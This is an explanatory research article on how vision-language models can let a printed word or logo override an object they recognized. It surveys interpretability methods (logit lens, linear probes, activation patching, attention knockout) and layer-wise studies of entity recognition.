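# When a Logo or a Written Word Overrides What a Vision-Language Model Has Recognized

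## How a vision-language model names what it sees, and how its layers are read

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photographs, answer questions about charts and screenshots, and identify products or places in pictures. Most VLMs combine a vision encoder, which turns an image into vectors, with a large language model, which produces text one piece at a time. In the textbook *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) counts a third component, the mechanism that lets the language model use the encoder's vectors.

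Text inside a picture can change a model's answer. In 2021, Goh and colleagues showed that adding words to an image could suppress its visual content in models that align images with text, and *Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (2026) describes the same weakness in current VLMs. Researchers call this manipulation a typographic attack. The resulting errors look alike in the output but can arise in different ways inside the network. Perhaps no layer encoded the object correctly, or perhaps earlier layers held the right identity and a later layer changed the answer to the written word. The second case is a late override, and telling it apart from a failure to recognize the object requires measurements inside the network.

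### From pixels to a word

In an invented example, a picture shows a white teapot with the word LAMP printed on its side. The prompt is "What object is this? Answer with one word." The teapot's shape is the identity signal, meaning the visual evidence of what the picture shows. The printed word is the competing cue, because it points to a different answer.

The vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each into a vector. Its layers then mix these vectors by attention, which gives each position a weighted sum of information from other positions. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* (2024) notes that attention in the encoder lets every square draw on every other. The vector for a patch of white porcelain can therefore pick up information about the letters beside it before it reaches the language model. Many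 encoders come from a contrastive model such as CLIP, which only scores how well an image and a text match.

Next, a projector (a trained map, usually a small network) converts the encoder's vectors into image tokens, which are vectors in the language model's space. LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that interpretability researchers often study, has 576 image tokens for each picture, according to *Visual Instruction Tuning Aligns Modalities through Abstraction* (Palacios, Basile and colleagues, 2026). *LatentLens* (Krojer, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) writes the whole input as one sequence, [p₁, …, pₘ, e₁, …, eₙ], where each p is an image token and each e is the vector of a piece of text. The same layers then process both kinds of vector.

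The language model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, at every position in the sequence, and each layer adds its output to it. Attention brings in information from other positions, while the multilayer perceptron transforms what the position already holds. As Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026) explain in *PatchLens*, a causal mask lets a position draw only on itself and earlier positions. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) points out that image tokens cannot benefit from text that comes after them. If the picture precedes the question, the teapot's image tokens are the same whatever the question is. A misleading sentence placed after the picture cannot alter them and can act only at the text positions.

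The answer comes from the last position of the prompt, the answer position. An output map called the unembedding turns the residual stream there into one score, or logit, for each entry in the vocabulary, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities. When only two answers are at issue, one number is enough:

margin = logit of the identity signal's answer − logit of the cue's answer

For the teapot, the margin is logit("teapot") − logit("lamp"). A positive margin favors the shape and a negative one favors the printed word. Between these two answers, the probability of "teapot" is 1 / (1 + e^(−margin)), so a margin of 0 is an even split. Models split many names into several tokens. Lincroft and colleagues give the example of "Colosseum", which takes four in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. A margin normally compares only the first token of each answer, so it fails when both names start with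 the same token.

For the model to answer "teapot", information about the shape has to travel from the image positions to the answer position. *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models* (Salazar, Frank and colleagues, 2026) reports two routes: a direct route, in which the answer position attends to the image tokens, and a text-mediated route, in which the words of the question first absorb the visual information and the answer position takes it from them. Qwen3-VL-4B used the direct route when it named an object in reply to an open question. When the researchers replaced the states of the text tokens at every layer with states from a run on a different picture, the answer still followed the image tokens in all 200 synthetic cases and in 96.7% of 61 natural ones. Listing the candidate answers in the prompt shifted recognition toward the text-mediated route, while accuracy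 stayed about the same.

The token positions that receive image information also differ between models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) traced image information to the final token and to the role tokens, which mark whose turn it is to speak, and found no significant transfer to the words of the question. Finding an override requires knowing which positions to examine, and changing the prompt format can change those positions.

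### Two designs

LLaVA and the Qwen-VL family follow this design, placing image tokens in the prompt beside the words, though recent versions are slightly more complex. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a two-layer projector that merges each 2 × 2 block of encoder vectors into a single image token. It also describes DeepStack, which takes features from three levels of the vision encoder and adds them to the residual stream at the first three layers of the language model, so image features enter at several depths, all of them early.

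The alternative is to space cross-attention layers through the language model, which let the text positions draw on the vision encoder's output directly, without putting image vectors in the prompt. Llama 3.2 Vision works this way. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a cross-attention layer follows every fourth self-attention layer, and the image features come from layers 4, 8, 16, 24 and 31 of the vision encoder as well as its final layer. A layer deep in the language model can therefore use what the encoder computed in its early layers. The *MOSS-VL Technical Report* (2026) describes a current example, in which 12 of the 48 layers, at indices 2, 6 and so on up to 46, have access to the image and the other 36 process only text. Such a model has no image positions in its residual stream to inspect, so a researcher has to read the text positions and the vision encoder instead.

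### What "injected at a later layer" can mean

Papers on this subject speak of information entering, arriving or being injected at a later layer, and the phrase covers three different things.

*Late routing* happens in an ordinary run. The word LAMP is present in the image tokens from the first layer of the language model onward, and attention carries it to the answer position at some late layer. The depth at which this happens for written words depends on the model. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Where Vision Becomes Text*, took photographs containing text, made copies with the text painted out, and compared the activations. They then deleted the main directions of difference from the residual stream, layer by layer, and measured the drop in reading accuracy. The largest drop came at layer 26 in Qwen3-VL-2B (62.4 percentage points, 93% of the way through), at layer 18 of 36 in Qwen3-VL-4B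 (69.6 points), at layer 8 in Phi-4 (44.3 points, a quarter of the way through) and at layer 2 in InternVL3.5-4B (75.3 points).

If late layers are those in the second half of the network, the largest drop in Qwen3-VL-2B is clearly late, though that model was also sensitive between layers 8 and 15. The largest drop in Qwen3-VL-4B is on the border, and its location is uncertain because on another text-reading benchmark it fell at layer 30. The deletion also acted on all token positions at once, so it shows a depth at which information about the text is vulnerable, which may not be the depth at which the text reaches the answer position.

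*Late feeding* is part of a model's architecture and happens whatever the picture contains. In MOSS-VL, for example, the language model receives image features again at layer 46, close to its output. A model does not necessarily depend much on this late input. Palacios and colleagues found that Llama-3.2-Vision-90B could do without its last cross-attention layers, at least on ordinary questions. With only the cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 active, the model reached 103.5% of its normal performance across their benchmarks, compared with 39.5% when only the remaining ones were active.

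In *patching*, an experimenter copies an activation from one run into another at a chosen layer, say layer 24, and checks whether the answer changes. If it does, a state of that kind at layer 24 is enough to change the answer, but this doesn't show that the model ever produces such a state there by itself. Patching is a way to detect a late override, but the override itself has to come about through late routing or late feeding.

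### Three kinds of conflict

In a *prompt conflict*, the picture contradicts the text of the prompt, as when the user shows a teapot and writes that it is a lamp. The image and the text enter the model through separate channels, so the experimenter can change the text without changing the image.

An *in-image conflict* occurs when a word or logo contradicts the identity signal in the same picture. *SIGNPOST-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that plants misleading text in scenes, calls this text-vision conflict. It asked two earlier commercial models which country a picture showed, and the rate of text-dominated answers was 37.7% for Gemini-2.5-Flash and 56.8% for GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini marked only 13.9% of the doctored pictures as containing a conflict.

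Researchers call in-image conflict cross-modal even though the teapot and the letters both arrive as pixels through one encoder. Steinberg and Gal stress that text in a picture, unlike text in a prompt, must be extracted from visual features and then routed into the residual stream before it can affect the output. The strokes of L, A, M and P matter only because the model decodes them into a word whose meaning it learned from language, whereas the shape leads to "teapot" by visual resemblance. The conflict is therefore between a linguistic and a visual route to an answer, and it begins after the pixels have come in. Logos fit the label "cross-modal" less neatly. A brand name in distinctive lettering is partly text, but an emblem without letters contains no text to decode and affects the answer through a learned association between a visual pattern and a name.

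In a *knowledge conflict*, the picture contradicts the model's stored knowledge, meaning what it learned in training. A standard example is a blue banana. Recognizing the banana triggers a competing answer, "yellow", from the model's weights, so the experimenter has no cue to erase from the picture. The natural comparison is with another picture, such as the same banana in yellow or a blue object that has no usual color.

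### A test for a late override

Calling an error a late override involves three claims, and each needs evidence of its own.

1. The identity was encoded earlier: some earlier layer held "teapot".
2. The output names the competitor: the model answers "lamp".
3. The cue caused the change, and did so at a late layer.

A benchmark that evaluates a model's answers, such as *SIGNPOST-Bench*, provides evidence about the second claim but not the other two. The first claim is weaker than it may sound, because a network can represent "teapot" and "lamp" at the same time, and often will, since the picture contains both. Finding "teapot" at layer 10 shows that the model favored it there only if the margin at that layer is also positive.

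The third claim concerns both the cause of the override and where it happens. If the margin also collapses when the experimenter paints out the word, the word was not responsible. If the margin is already negative at layer 3, the word is responsible but the override is early. The claim also needs to specify which network "late" refers to, because a VLM contains two deep networks. A cue may displace the identity signal in the last layers of the vision encoder, and the language model would then receive image tokens in which that signal has already been displaced.

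### Reading a margin with the logit lens

The logit lens is the simplest way to follow the margin through the language model. It takes the output map, which normally applies only to the last layer, and applies it to a middle layer as though the network stopped there. This gives provisional logits for every word.

To continue the invented example, suppose the language model has 32 layers and the lens at the answer position gives a margin of +2.5 at layer 16. That corresponds to a 92% probability for "teapot" when only the two answers are compared. At the output, the margin is −3.0, or 5%, so the favored answer changed somewhere in the second half of the language model. These readings settle the second claim of the test and support the first, but they don't show what caused the change.

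Logit-lens readings may also be wrong about the timing. Lincroft and colleagues warn that a token ranking first at a middle layer may be overwritten later, and that information the model relies on may never appear as a top-ranked token. In *LatentLens*, Krojer and colleagues compared image tokens with a large store of word states taken from the middle of the language model, where words already carry their context. An AI judge then decided whether the nearest matches described the picture. Across 15 VLMs, 68% of image tokens were interpretable this way, against 24% with the logit lens. The gap was largest in the early layers.

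The logit lens can also be biased. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that it systematically gives some vocabulary items more probability than the final layer does, in some models until the very end of the network. A margin of +2.5 for "teapot" at layer 16 might therefore partly reflect a bias toward that token whatever the picture shows. Measuring the margin between the same two words on unrelated pictures would reveal this. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) reports a severe case in which the lens decoded image tokens at layers 26 to 28 as commas, articles and prepositions. Words such as "bench" and "refrigerator" appeared only after the researchers removed a component shared with text in general.

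The layer at which image tokens first decode to the correct object name also varies between objects. In *Encoded but Unused* (2026), tokens on a plate decoded to "plate" only from the middle layers on, while those on a hat and a bowl decoded correctly in the earliest layers.

The strongest objection to a claim of late override is that the lens may show when an answer becomes readable, not when the network determined it. Palacios and colleagues compared the lens with a trained classifier at the last token of the prompt, on multiple-choice questions. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the classifier's accuracy leveled off at about layer 14, near the accuracy of the full model, while the lens's accuracy caught up only in later layers. They interpret those later layers as aligning an existing answer with the output vocabulary. In the teapot case, "lamp" could likewise already be dominant at layer 16 in a form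 the lens does not detect. The apparent switch after that layer would then reflect translation into the output vocabulary rather than an override.

### Linear probes

The trained classifier in that comparison is a linear probe. A researcher collects activations from one layer for many pictures, labels each picture with a property, such as the object shown, and fits a classifier that predicts the property from a weighted sum of the activation's entries. High accuracy on new pictures means the layer encodes the property in a simple form, whether or not the output map can express it. A probe is often better evidence than the lens for the first claim of the test, and it also works inside the vision encoder, where the vocabulary does not apply.

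Tartaglini, Grant and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models*, used probes to find out why VLMs misreport the coordinates of points in scatter plots. They trained 16 probes at each layer, one for each combination of shape and color, on 1,200 images, and tested them on 400 images with coordinate pairs absent from the training set. The probes reached 100% accuracy in the vision encoders of all three models, so the encoders held the right coordinates even when the model's answer was wrong. The probes did worse in the language models, and in LLaVA-OneVision their accuracy dropped sharply and never recovered.

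Tartaglini and colleagues acknowledge that a failed probe shows only that the property is not *linearly* decodable, and that a successful one does not show whether or how the model uses the information. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026) describes a similar limit of a related method. The share of directions that respond to particular objects falls between the shallow and middle layers of the language model, but this alone does not establish that object information is gone, since the information may have spread over many directions.

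A rise in probe accuracy can also mislead, because a property found at a late layer may have been reconstructed there instead of carried through from the early layers. *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers at each layer to predict where in the picture an image token came from. Accuracy was high early in the vision encoder, had largely dropped away by the encoder's last layers, and then climbed again to a peak around layer 12 of the language model in LLaVA-7B. The language model had apparently rebuilt the layout from signals at the four corners and the order of the tokens.

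A probe for "teapot" trained on ordinary product photographs may learn to respond to the printed word TEAPOT as well as to the shape, so its output can mislead when the word and the object in an image conflict. Separating the two responses requires pictures in which word and shape vary independently.

### Activation patching

Neither the lens nor a probe alters anything, so neither can show cause. Activation patching can. The method needs two inputs that differ in one respect, and three runs. The *source* run is the teapot without the word. The *target* run is the teapot with the word. In the third run the researcher feeds in the target picture again but overwrites one activation, at a chosen layer and position, with its counterpart from the source run. If the answer moves toward the source's answer, that activation carried something that made the difference. The standard score puts the movement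 on a common scale:

score = (patched margin − target margin) / (source margin − target margin)

A score of 0 means the patch did not change the margin, and a score of 1 means it fully restored the source's margin. In the invented case, the target margin is −3.0. Suppose the source margin is +3.0 and a patch at the answer position at layer 20 raises the output margin to 0. The score is (0 + 3.0) / (3.0 + 3.0) = 0.5. The two answers are now tied, and the patch has undone half of the word's effect on the margin. The other half remains, either because attention brought in more of the word after layer 20 or because the word also acted through other text positions.

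Researchers repeat the patch at each layer because a single score gives little information about depth. Patching the answer position at an early layer should have no effect if the cue has not arrived there yet, because the image tokens still hold LAMP and later attention will copy it to the answer position. At layers where the cue has already arrived, the same patch removes it, and the score rises toward 1. Patching the image tokens gives the opposite pattern, with high scores until the answer position has received the cue and low scores afterward. The layer at which the two curves cross is the best available estimate of when the cue took effect. Scores near 1 in the last few layers of the answer position are not useful evidence, because a patch there practically replaces the output.

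Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend measuring with logit differences, such as the margin. Salazar and colleagues apply the same formula to probabilities, which can give a different score. If the patch in the example had raised the margin to +1.5, the score would be 0.75 by margin but about 0.85 by two-way probability, because probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1. Zhang and Nanda also found that measuring with probabilities can miss components that work against the right answer, which is a serious problem when looking for the components that push "teapot" down.

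Zhang and Nanda also warn against corrupting the second input with random noise when a meaningful alternative could be swapped in, as some studies have done. In GPT-2 XL, a text-only model, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as word swaps did, and they suspect that noise pushes the network into states it never enters in normal use. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (Golovanevsky, Rudman and colleagues, 2024) applied this lesson to images, using pairs that differ in one meaning, such as a puppy and a goat lying on grass. With these pairs the middle layers stood out, whereas with noise only the last had. The teapot image and its copy with the word painted out are a pair of the same kind. This pair is still imperfect because the painting-out may leave a smudge, and a patch will carry over the smudge's effect along with that of the missing word.

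The size of a patch also affects the result. Tartaglini and colleagues swapped the encoder vectors covering the data points of one scatter plot for those of another. At the first layer this replaced the answer every time, as expected, since a swap there amounts to pasting in the other picture. The same swap worked less and less often deeper in the encoder, as the information spread to neighboring vectors. A low score for one small patch can therefore mean that the information is elsewhere or spread across many places.

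### Ablation

Patching replaces an activation, while ablation removes a component's output to test whether the behavior depends on it. Steinberg and Gal ranked the 720 attention heads of Qwen3-VL-4B by how strongly they attend to text regions. Silencing the top 93 reduced accuracy in reading text by 8.2 points, while silencing 93 randomly chosen heads reduced it by only 2.1 points on average over ten draws. Without this control, the 8.2-point drop would be hard to interpret, because removing about an eighth of the heads might impair almost any ability.

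A common variant, attention knockout, blocks one set of positions from attending to another. Palacios and colleagues combined it with skipping the image tokens' own updates, in windows of five layers. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this did the most damage around layer 8 and had almost no effect at the start or end of the language model, which suggests that little information moves from the image tokens in late layers. Yet Salazar and colleagues found by patching that, in Qwen3-VL-4B, the answer position draws an object's identity from the image tokens at later layers. The two studies used different models and tasks, and Palacios and colleagues averaged over six broad benchmarks, none built around a conflict. The difference in methods may also explain part of the disagreement.

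In their own knockout experiments, Salazar and colleagues blocked the direct route from image tokens to the answer position at every layer. Patching had shown that the model uses this route, yet recognition accuracy did not fall on synthetic pictures and rose by 1.4 points on natural ones. The information went through the question's words instead. A model can therefore use a path heavily even if blocking that path changes nothing. If a researcher cuts the heads that carry LAMP to the answer position and the model still answers "lamp", the word may have reached that position through the question's words.

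## At which layer a pictured person, place or brand is identified

A logo or a printed word can override an identity only if the model has already encoded that identity. The layer at which the model encodes it depends on what counts as identifying something. The image tokens may hold enough information to distinguish LeBron James from other people well before his name reaches the answer position, and the name may reach that position too late for the model to use what it knows about him. Most of the measurements come from pictures with no conflicting logo or word, so they are mainly evidence for the first part of the test for a late override, which is whether the model encoded the identity earlier.

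### Recognizing an entity and recalling facts about it

*Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models* (Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) introduces PopVQA, a dataset built to separate recognition from factual knowledge. It pairs 15,395 images with well-known entities, which are named people, places or things. Celebrities make up 63.6% of the pairs, landmarks 18%, paintings 14.6% and brand logos 3.8%. Each entity comes with at least two questions drawn from Wikidata, a public database of facts. For example, one question is who the spouse of Robin Williams is. In the picture version, the model receives a photograph of Williams, and the question refers to him only as the subject of the image.

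The researchers first asked each model to name the subject of each picture and kept only the subjects it named correctly, so that failed recognition could not explain a wrong answer to a factual question. All five models still answered less accurately when shown the picture than when given the name.

| Model | Entities named correctly | Accuracy from picture | Accuracy from name | Drop (points) |
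|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 925 | 27.6% | 45.3% | 17.7 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, CLIP encoder | 844 | 21.6% | 37.8% | 16.3 |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B, SigLIP encoder | 660 | 20.1% | 37.7% | 17.6 |
| LLaVA-1.6-34B | 1,286 | 53.4% | 65.6% | 12.1 |
| Qwen2-VL | 3,143 | 43.3% | 47.6% | 4.3 |

For brand logos alone, the drop was 16.2 points in LLaVA-1.5-7B and 4.9 in Qwen2-VL. Paintings were an exception in Qwen2-VL, which did 16.8 points better with the picture, apparently because the picture helped it guess.

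When asked for a celebrity's spouse, parent or child, the models often gave the celebrity's own name. Cohen and colleagues take this as a sign that the models identified the celebrity with too few layers left to look up the fact. But a general tendency to caption pictures could produce the same error, so the error is weak evidence about how late identification happens.

*Failing to See or Failing to Know?* (2026) adds a step to this design. If a model recognizes an entity but gets the fact wrong, the researchers ask again with the entity's name written into the question. If the model then answers correctly, they classify the first error as a failure to recall the fact from the picture, and if it is wrong again, they classify the fact as unknown. They caution that these labels summarize behavior and do not prove whether a fact is stored in the model's parameters. For logos, this means that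 a wrong answer about who makes a product may reflect failed recall even when a rival's logo is in view.

### Swapping one entity for another partway through

Cohen and colleagues tested at which layer information about a subject's identity moves out of the image tokens. They ran a model on two pictures and asked it to name the subject of each. At a chosen layer, they copied all the image-token states from the second run into the first and let the first run continue. The model should name the second subject if the states are copied before enough information about the first has moved out of the image tokens.

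The language model in LLaVA-1.5-7B has 32 layers. Replacing one entity's states with another's at any layer up to 14 made the model name the second entity every time, whatever the types of the two entities. For example, a run that began with LeBron James ended with "Spotify" when the researchers put in the states of a Spotify logo at layer 14. When the swap was made at layer 20, the answer switched abruptly to the original entity. In LLaVA-MORE-8B, the two answers became equally frequent at layer 17 with the SigLIP encoder and at layer 24 with the CLIP encoder, where the change was more gradual. When the swap came after layer 25, the models reliably named the original entity.

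The Spotify case resembles an override, but the swap removed the information about James from the image tokens, leaving only the logo. In a real photograph of him wearing a Spotify shirt, the image tokens would contain information about both. The experiment shows that any information about James in the text positions by layer 14 was not enough to outweigh the new image information. Perhaps the text positions contained very little about him, or perhaps information that arrives later has more influence.

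A second experiment tested whether the image tokens needed all those layers of processing. The researchers copied the image-token states from an early layer into every following layer up to about layer 20, which froze the image tokens but still let the text positions read them. With the states frozen from the start, the SigLIP version of LLaVA-MORE-8B still named almost half of the entities it normally recognized, and the CLIP version named over 30%. LLaVA-1.5-7B needed more processing and caught up only when the freeze began at layer 13.

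For many entities, the vision encoder in LLaVA-MORE-8B supplied a usable identity before the language model processed the image tokens. This early availability did not narrow the gap in factual recall. In the CLIP version, the gap was 18.2 points for entities that were still identified after an early freeze and 15.4 points for the rest. Cohen and colleagues suggest that the identity was present early but did not reach the question's words soon enough to help. A claim that an identity "was encoded earlier" should therefore include the token positions, since an identity present only in the image tokens may not yet make any answer more likely.

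### Too late for the language model's memory

Venhoff, Khakzar and colleagues (2025), in *Too Late to Recall*, offer a more specific explanation of the gap. Earlier research on text-only language models had found that factual recall depends heavily on the perceptrons in early layers, which add facts associated with a name at that name's tokens. Later layers then move the relevant fact to the last token position. If a vision-language model identifies a pictured entity only in its middle layers, the identity forms too late for the early perceptrons to add the associated facts.

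The researchers compared 14 VLMs with their underlying language models or, if a model had been trained on images and text together from the start, with the same model given text-only input. Each comparison used 1,000 questions about entities that the VLM had named correctly. Eleven of the 14 did worse with pictures. Accuracy fell from 41% to 23% in LLaVA-MORE-8B and from 30% to 19% in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Even Pixtral-Large, with 124 billion parameters, fell from 68% to 56%. Qwen2.5-VL-7B lost only 2 points, Qwen2.5-VL-72B gained 4, and the two Gemma 3 models lost nothing.

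Venhoff and colleagues looked for the components responsible using attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of many patches at once. When the entity was named in text, early layers at the name's tokens and middle-to-late layers at the last position both mattered. When it was shown in a picture, three LLaVA models relied only on the middle-to-late layers, whereas Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B used both early and middle-to-late layers. They corrupted the inputs with random noise, which Zhang and Nanda advise against, so the difference between models is more reliable than the exact layers.

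An intervention supports the explanation. For each LLaVA model, the researchers chose 100 questions that the language model answered correctly but the VLM did not. They then copied the perceptron outputs for the name from the language model's early layers into the VLM's run. This recovered 35% of the lost answers on average, compared with 16% when they patched random positions. Moving the VLM's own later image-token states back to earlier layers recovered 13%.

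The 35% figure is somewhat inflated because the procedure picked the position where a patch would push the VLM most strongly toward the language model's answer, and the researchers reported the range of layers that worked best. Even with these choices, about two thirds of the errors remained, so either the missing early step explains only part of the gap or the patch was a poor substitute for it.

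The same study used linear probes to find the layer at which the identity becomes detectable. The researchers paired each of 2,500 images from 50 ImageNet categories with a factual question, then trained probes at each layer to predict the category from the average hidden state of the question's words. In the LLaVA models, accuracy was poor in early layers and rose sharply in the middle-to-late layers. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, it was high at every layer.

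These probes read the question's words, so they show when the identity reached those words. The image tokens may have held it earlier. The categories are also kinds of things, and these may be easier to recognize than individual people or brands. GPT-4.1 wrote each question for the category shown, so the wording may have hinted at the answer. But hints alone cannot explain the contrast between models, because the LLaVA probes did badly in early layers with the same kind of question.

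If the contrast is right, an override could occur in different layers in the two models. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, the text positions acquire the identity around the middle layers, so a cue would have to displace it in the layers that remain. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the identity could be present alongside the question through most of the layers before a cue displaced it.

Venhoff and colleagues also checked some of the images they had excluded because Pixtral-12B named them wrongly. One showed the Grand Palace Hotel with a European Union flag on it, and the model answered "European Union". The flag apparently overrode the building, as in a logo conflict. But the researchers took no readings inside the network for this image, and the model may never have recognized the hotel. The case therefore supports only the test's second claim, that the output names the competitor.

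### Names at image tokens and shared features

An earlier approach was to read names directly from the image tokens. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* applied the logit lens to LLaVA-1.5 on 170 photographs, each containing a large object. At the best layer for each photograph, 23.7% of the tokens covering the object decoded to its name. The best layer was, on average, layer 25.7 of 33. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the share was 6.5%, at an average layer of 25.1 of 29.

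The swap experiment suggests that LLaVA-1.5-7B identifies the subject earlier than these figures indicate. They place identification more than three quarters of the way through the language model, but after layer 20 the model usually kept its original answer even when the image tokens changed. Image tokens apparently become easiest to decode as names when the answer no longer depends much on them. The lens therefore gives the latest layer at which recognition could happen here, and it may happen much earlier.

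The study's ablations show more clearly which tokens carry the evidence for an object. The researchers replaced the tokens covering a small object and its immediate surroundings, about 33 of 576, with an average image token. LLaVA-1.5 then left the object out of 72% of the descriptions that had mentioned it and failed 87% of the specific questions about objects that it had previously answered correctly. Replacing 40 random tokens caused these failures in only 2% and 0% of cases. This complicates experiments with labels, because a word printed on a teapot shares tokens with the teapot's surface or lies next to them, so removing the word's tokens may also remove evidence of the teapot's shape.

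In *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) looked for recognizable concepts inside Gemma-3-4B, whose language model has 34 layers. For each layer, they trained a transcoder, a wide network that imitates the layer's perceptron while keeping only 48 units active at a time. Each unit, or feature, ideally responds to one concept. The researchers then traced how active features influenced one another and the answer.

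Features that responded to both a thing's appearance and its meaning in language appeared only from about layer 20. In earlier layers, most features responded to a single modality. For a picture of Mars, a general feature for planets fed into more specific ones, which converged on a feature for both the planet's appearance and the word "Mars".

This finding seems to conflict with that of Venhoff and colleagues, who found identities in early layers of Gemma-3-12B. But the models differ in size, and the methods measure different things. A probe succeeds if any weighted sum of activations separates the categories, whereas a joint feature requires the same unit to activate for both the picture and the word. A model may carry a visual identity that a probe can decode for many layers before any one unit activates for both the picture and the name.

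To test for a causal effect, Yang and colleagues gave the model a picture of Mars with the words "This is the planet". In the middle layers, they suppressed the visual features for Mars and activated those found in a run with a picture of Earth. Features in later layers then changed to Earth-related ones, and so did the answer. This intervention is more selective than replacing every image token, and it indicates that visual features in the middle layers controlled which planet the model named.

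This is only one example in one model. The researchers grouped the features by hand and judged the effects by inspection, using a version of the model in which transcoders replaced the multilayer perceptrons. They also introduced the competing identity, Earth, which nothing in the picture suggested. In the study's other notable error, the model said a six-fingered hand had five fingers, which raises the separate question of whether it ever encoded the extra finger.

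### How late the model still reads the image

The clearest evidence on which layers matter comes from attention knockout. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, Cohen and colleagues blocked the question and the generated words from attending to the image tokens, from a chosen layer to the end. The model could no longer name the entity when they blocked the second half of the layers, but blocking only the last third had little effect. The effect changed sharply as the starting layer moved from 15 to 20.

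Another experiment blocked attention from the first layer up to a chosen one. Each added layer increased the damage, but the model could start processing the image quite late and still name most entities. In one example, it still recognized LeBron James with layers up to 10 blocked, but with layers up to 19 blocked it described a man in a yellow shirt holding a basketball. The later layers could therefore extract some visual content when the earlier ones were blocked, even though they contributed little in a normal run.

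Kaduri, Bagon and Dekel (2024), in *What's in the Image?*, found a similar pattern in a much larger model, InternVL2-76B, which has 80 layers. They asked it to describe 80 photographs while they blocked access to the image at some layers, then compared the objects it mentioned with those in its normal descriptions. The F1 score, which falls when objects are omitted or invented, reached only about 0.8 even without real damage to the descriptions, because the judging was noisy. Blocking the image after layer 40 hardly changed the score, and it stayed between 0.75 and 0.81 when only layers 20 to 40 had access to the image.

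To trace where the image information went, Kaduri and colleagues also blocked the generated words from attending to the image at every layer, while letting the words of the prompt do so. The descriptions still scored 0.4, so the prompt "describe the image" held a rough summary of the picture. The descriptions got some details wrong, such as calling an officer's white cap black. When they blocked the prompt's words instead, the score fell to zero.

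In a further test, the model answered new yes-or-no questions using only the states of those prompt words. It was 70% accurate on celebrities, compared with 83% when it had the whole image and 50% from guessing. On written text, it was 55% accurate, compared with 67.5% with the whole image. The states therefore held some information about who was shown but little about what was written, at least when the prompt asked for a general description.

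Palacios and colleagues' results for Llama 3.2 Vision 90B fit the same pattern. The cross-attention layers between layers 10 and 65 were enough to preserve overall performance, and starting at layer 15 instead still retained 99.8% of it. On open-ended questions, performance dropped slightly, with the layers from 10 to 65 retaining 96.8%. These were general benchmarks, not dedicated tests of named people or brands.

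*Rethinking Visual Token Retention in Multimodal Reasoning* (2026) reports the same depth pattern in models that write out their reasoning. Removing image tokens had the strongest effect in intermediate layers and a weaker effect in the last ones. The image's influence also faded as the reasoning went on.

In some models and tasks, however, late layers do use the image. *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models* stopped the last position from attending to an object's tokens and their neighbors.

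LLaVA-1.5 kept 82% of its correct answers when the block covered layers 15 to 24 and 89% when it covered layers 21 to 31, so late reading mattered for roughly one in ten of the 100 questions. In the swap experiment on the CLIP version of LLaVA-MORE-8B, the two answers were equally frequent at layer 24, which also implies some late reading.

Written words may be the most important exception. According to *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM* (2026), attention to image tokens declines with depth on general tasks but stays high through the middle and deep layers on tasks that require reading text. High attention does not prove that the model uses those tokens, but Steinberg and Gal's deletion experiment in Qwen3-VL-2B, where the largest drop came at layer 26, also suggests that information about text can matter in very late layers.

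### What a late override could draw on

If the answer position barely attends to the image in the last third of the network, a logo or word that changes the answer in those layers must do so through information that attention copied to the text positions in earlier layers.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (2026) proposes a similar explanation for visual question answering in general. Blocking the image in late layers may have little effect because the model has already transferred the relevant visual information to its representations of the question's words. On this account, most of the transfer happens in the first 10 of 32 layers, and layers 20 to 32 work mainly with information in linguistic form.

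The copied cue may be stored at particular words in the prompt. In knockout experiments on Qwen2.5-VL, *From Vision to Language* (2026) found that visual information passed mainly through answer-option words that named visible things. If a prompt asks "teapot or lamp?", evidence from the printed word may therefore collect at the option "lamp".

Late layers can also reorganize information already present at the answer position, so a large change in the state there does not require new visual information at that depth. Palacios and colleagues gave LLaVA-1.5-7B classification questions with ten lettered options in shuffled order. At layer 12, about 90% of the nearest neighbors of a final-token state came from pictures of the same class. In later layers, the states grouped by answer letter instead, and the share of same-class neighbors fell below 40%.

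To show that a late override uses a copied cue, a researcher would need to experiment on conflicting pictures. Suppose a 32-layer model is given the picture of the teapot with LAMP printed on it, and the margin favors "teapot" at layer 20 but ends at −3.0. The researcher blocks every text position from attending to the image tokens from layer 21 onward. If the final margin stays near −3.0, the word had already been copied to the text positions, and later layers used that copy to produce the answer. If the margin rises to +2.0, the later layers were still drawing the word from the image tokens. The same block should leave the answer "teapot" unchanged on the picture without the word; otherwise, the result may only reflect general damage to the model.

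To find the copy, the researcher next replaces the states of the question's words at layer 21 with those from the picture without LAMP, keeping the block in place so that the image tokens cannot supply the word again. If the margin becomes positive, the original states held the cue. If it stays negative, the researcher makes the same replacement at the answer position.

A positive reading at layer 20 should also be checked with a probe that separates the shape from the printed word. In Llama 3.2 Vision, the equivalent experiment would switch off the cross-attention layers after layer 65 while the model processes the image of the labeled teapot. If the model still answers "lamp", that answer did not depend on the late layers having access to the label.

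## A written label on an object

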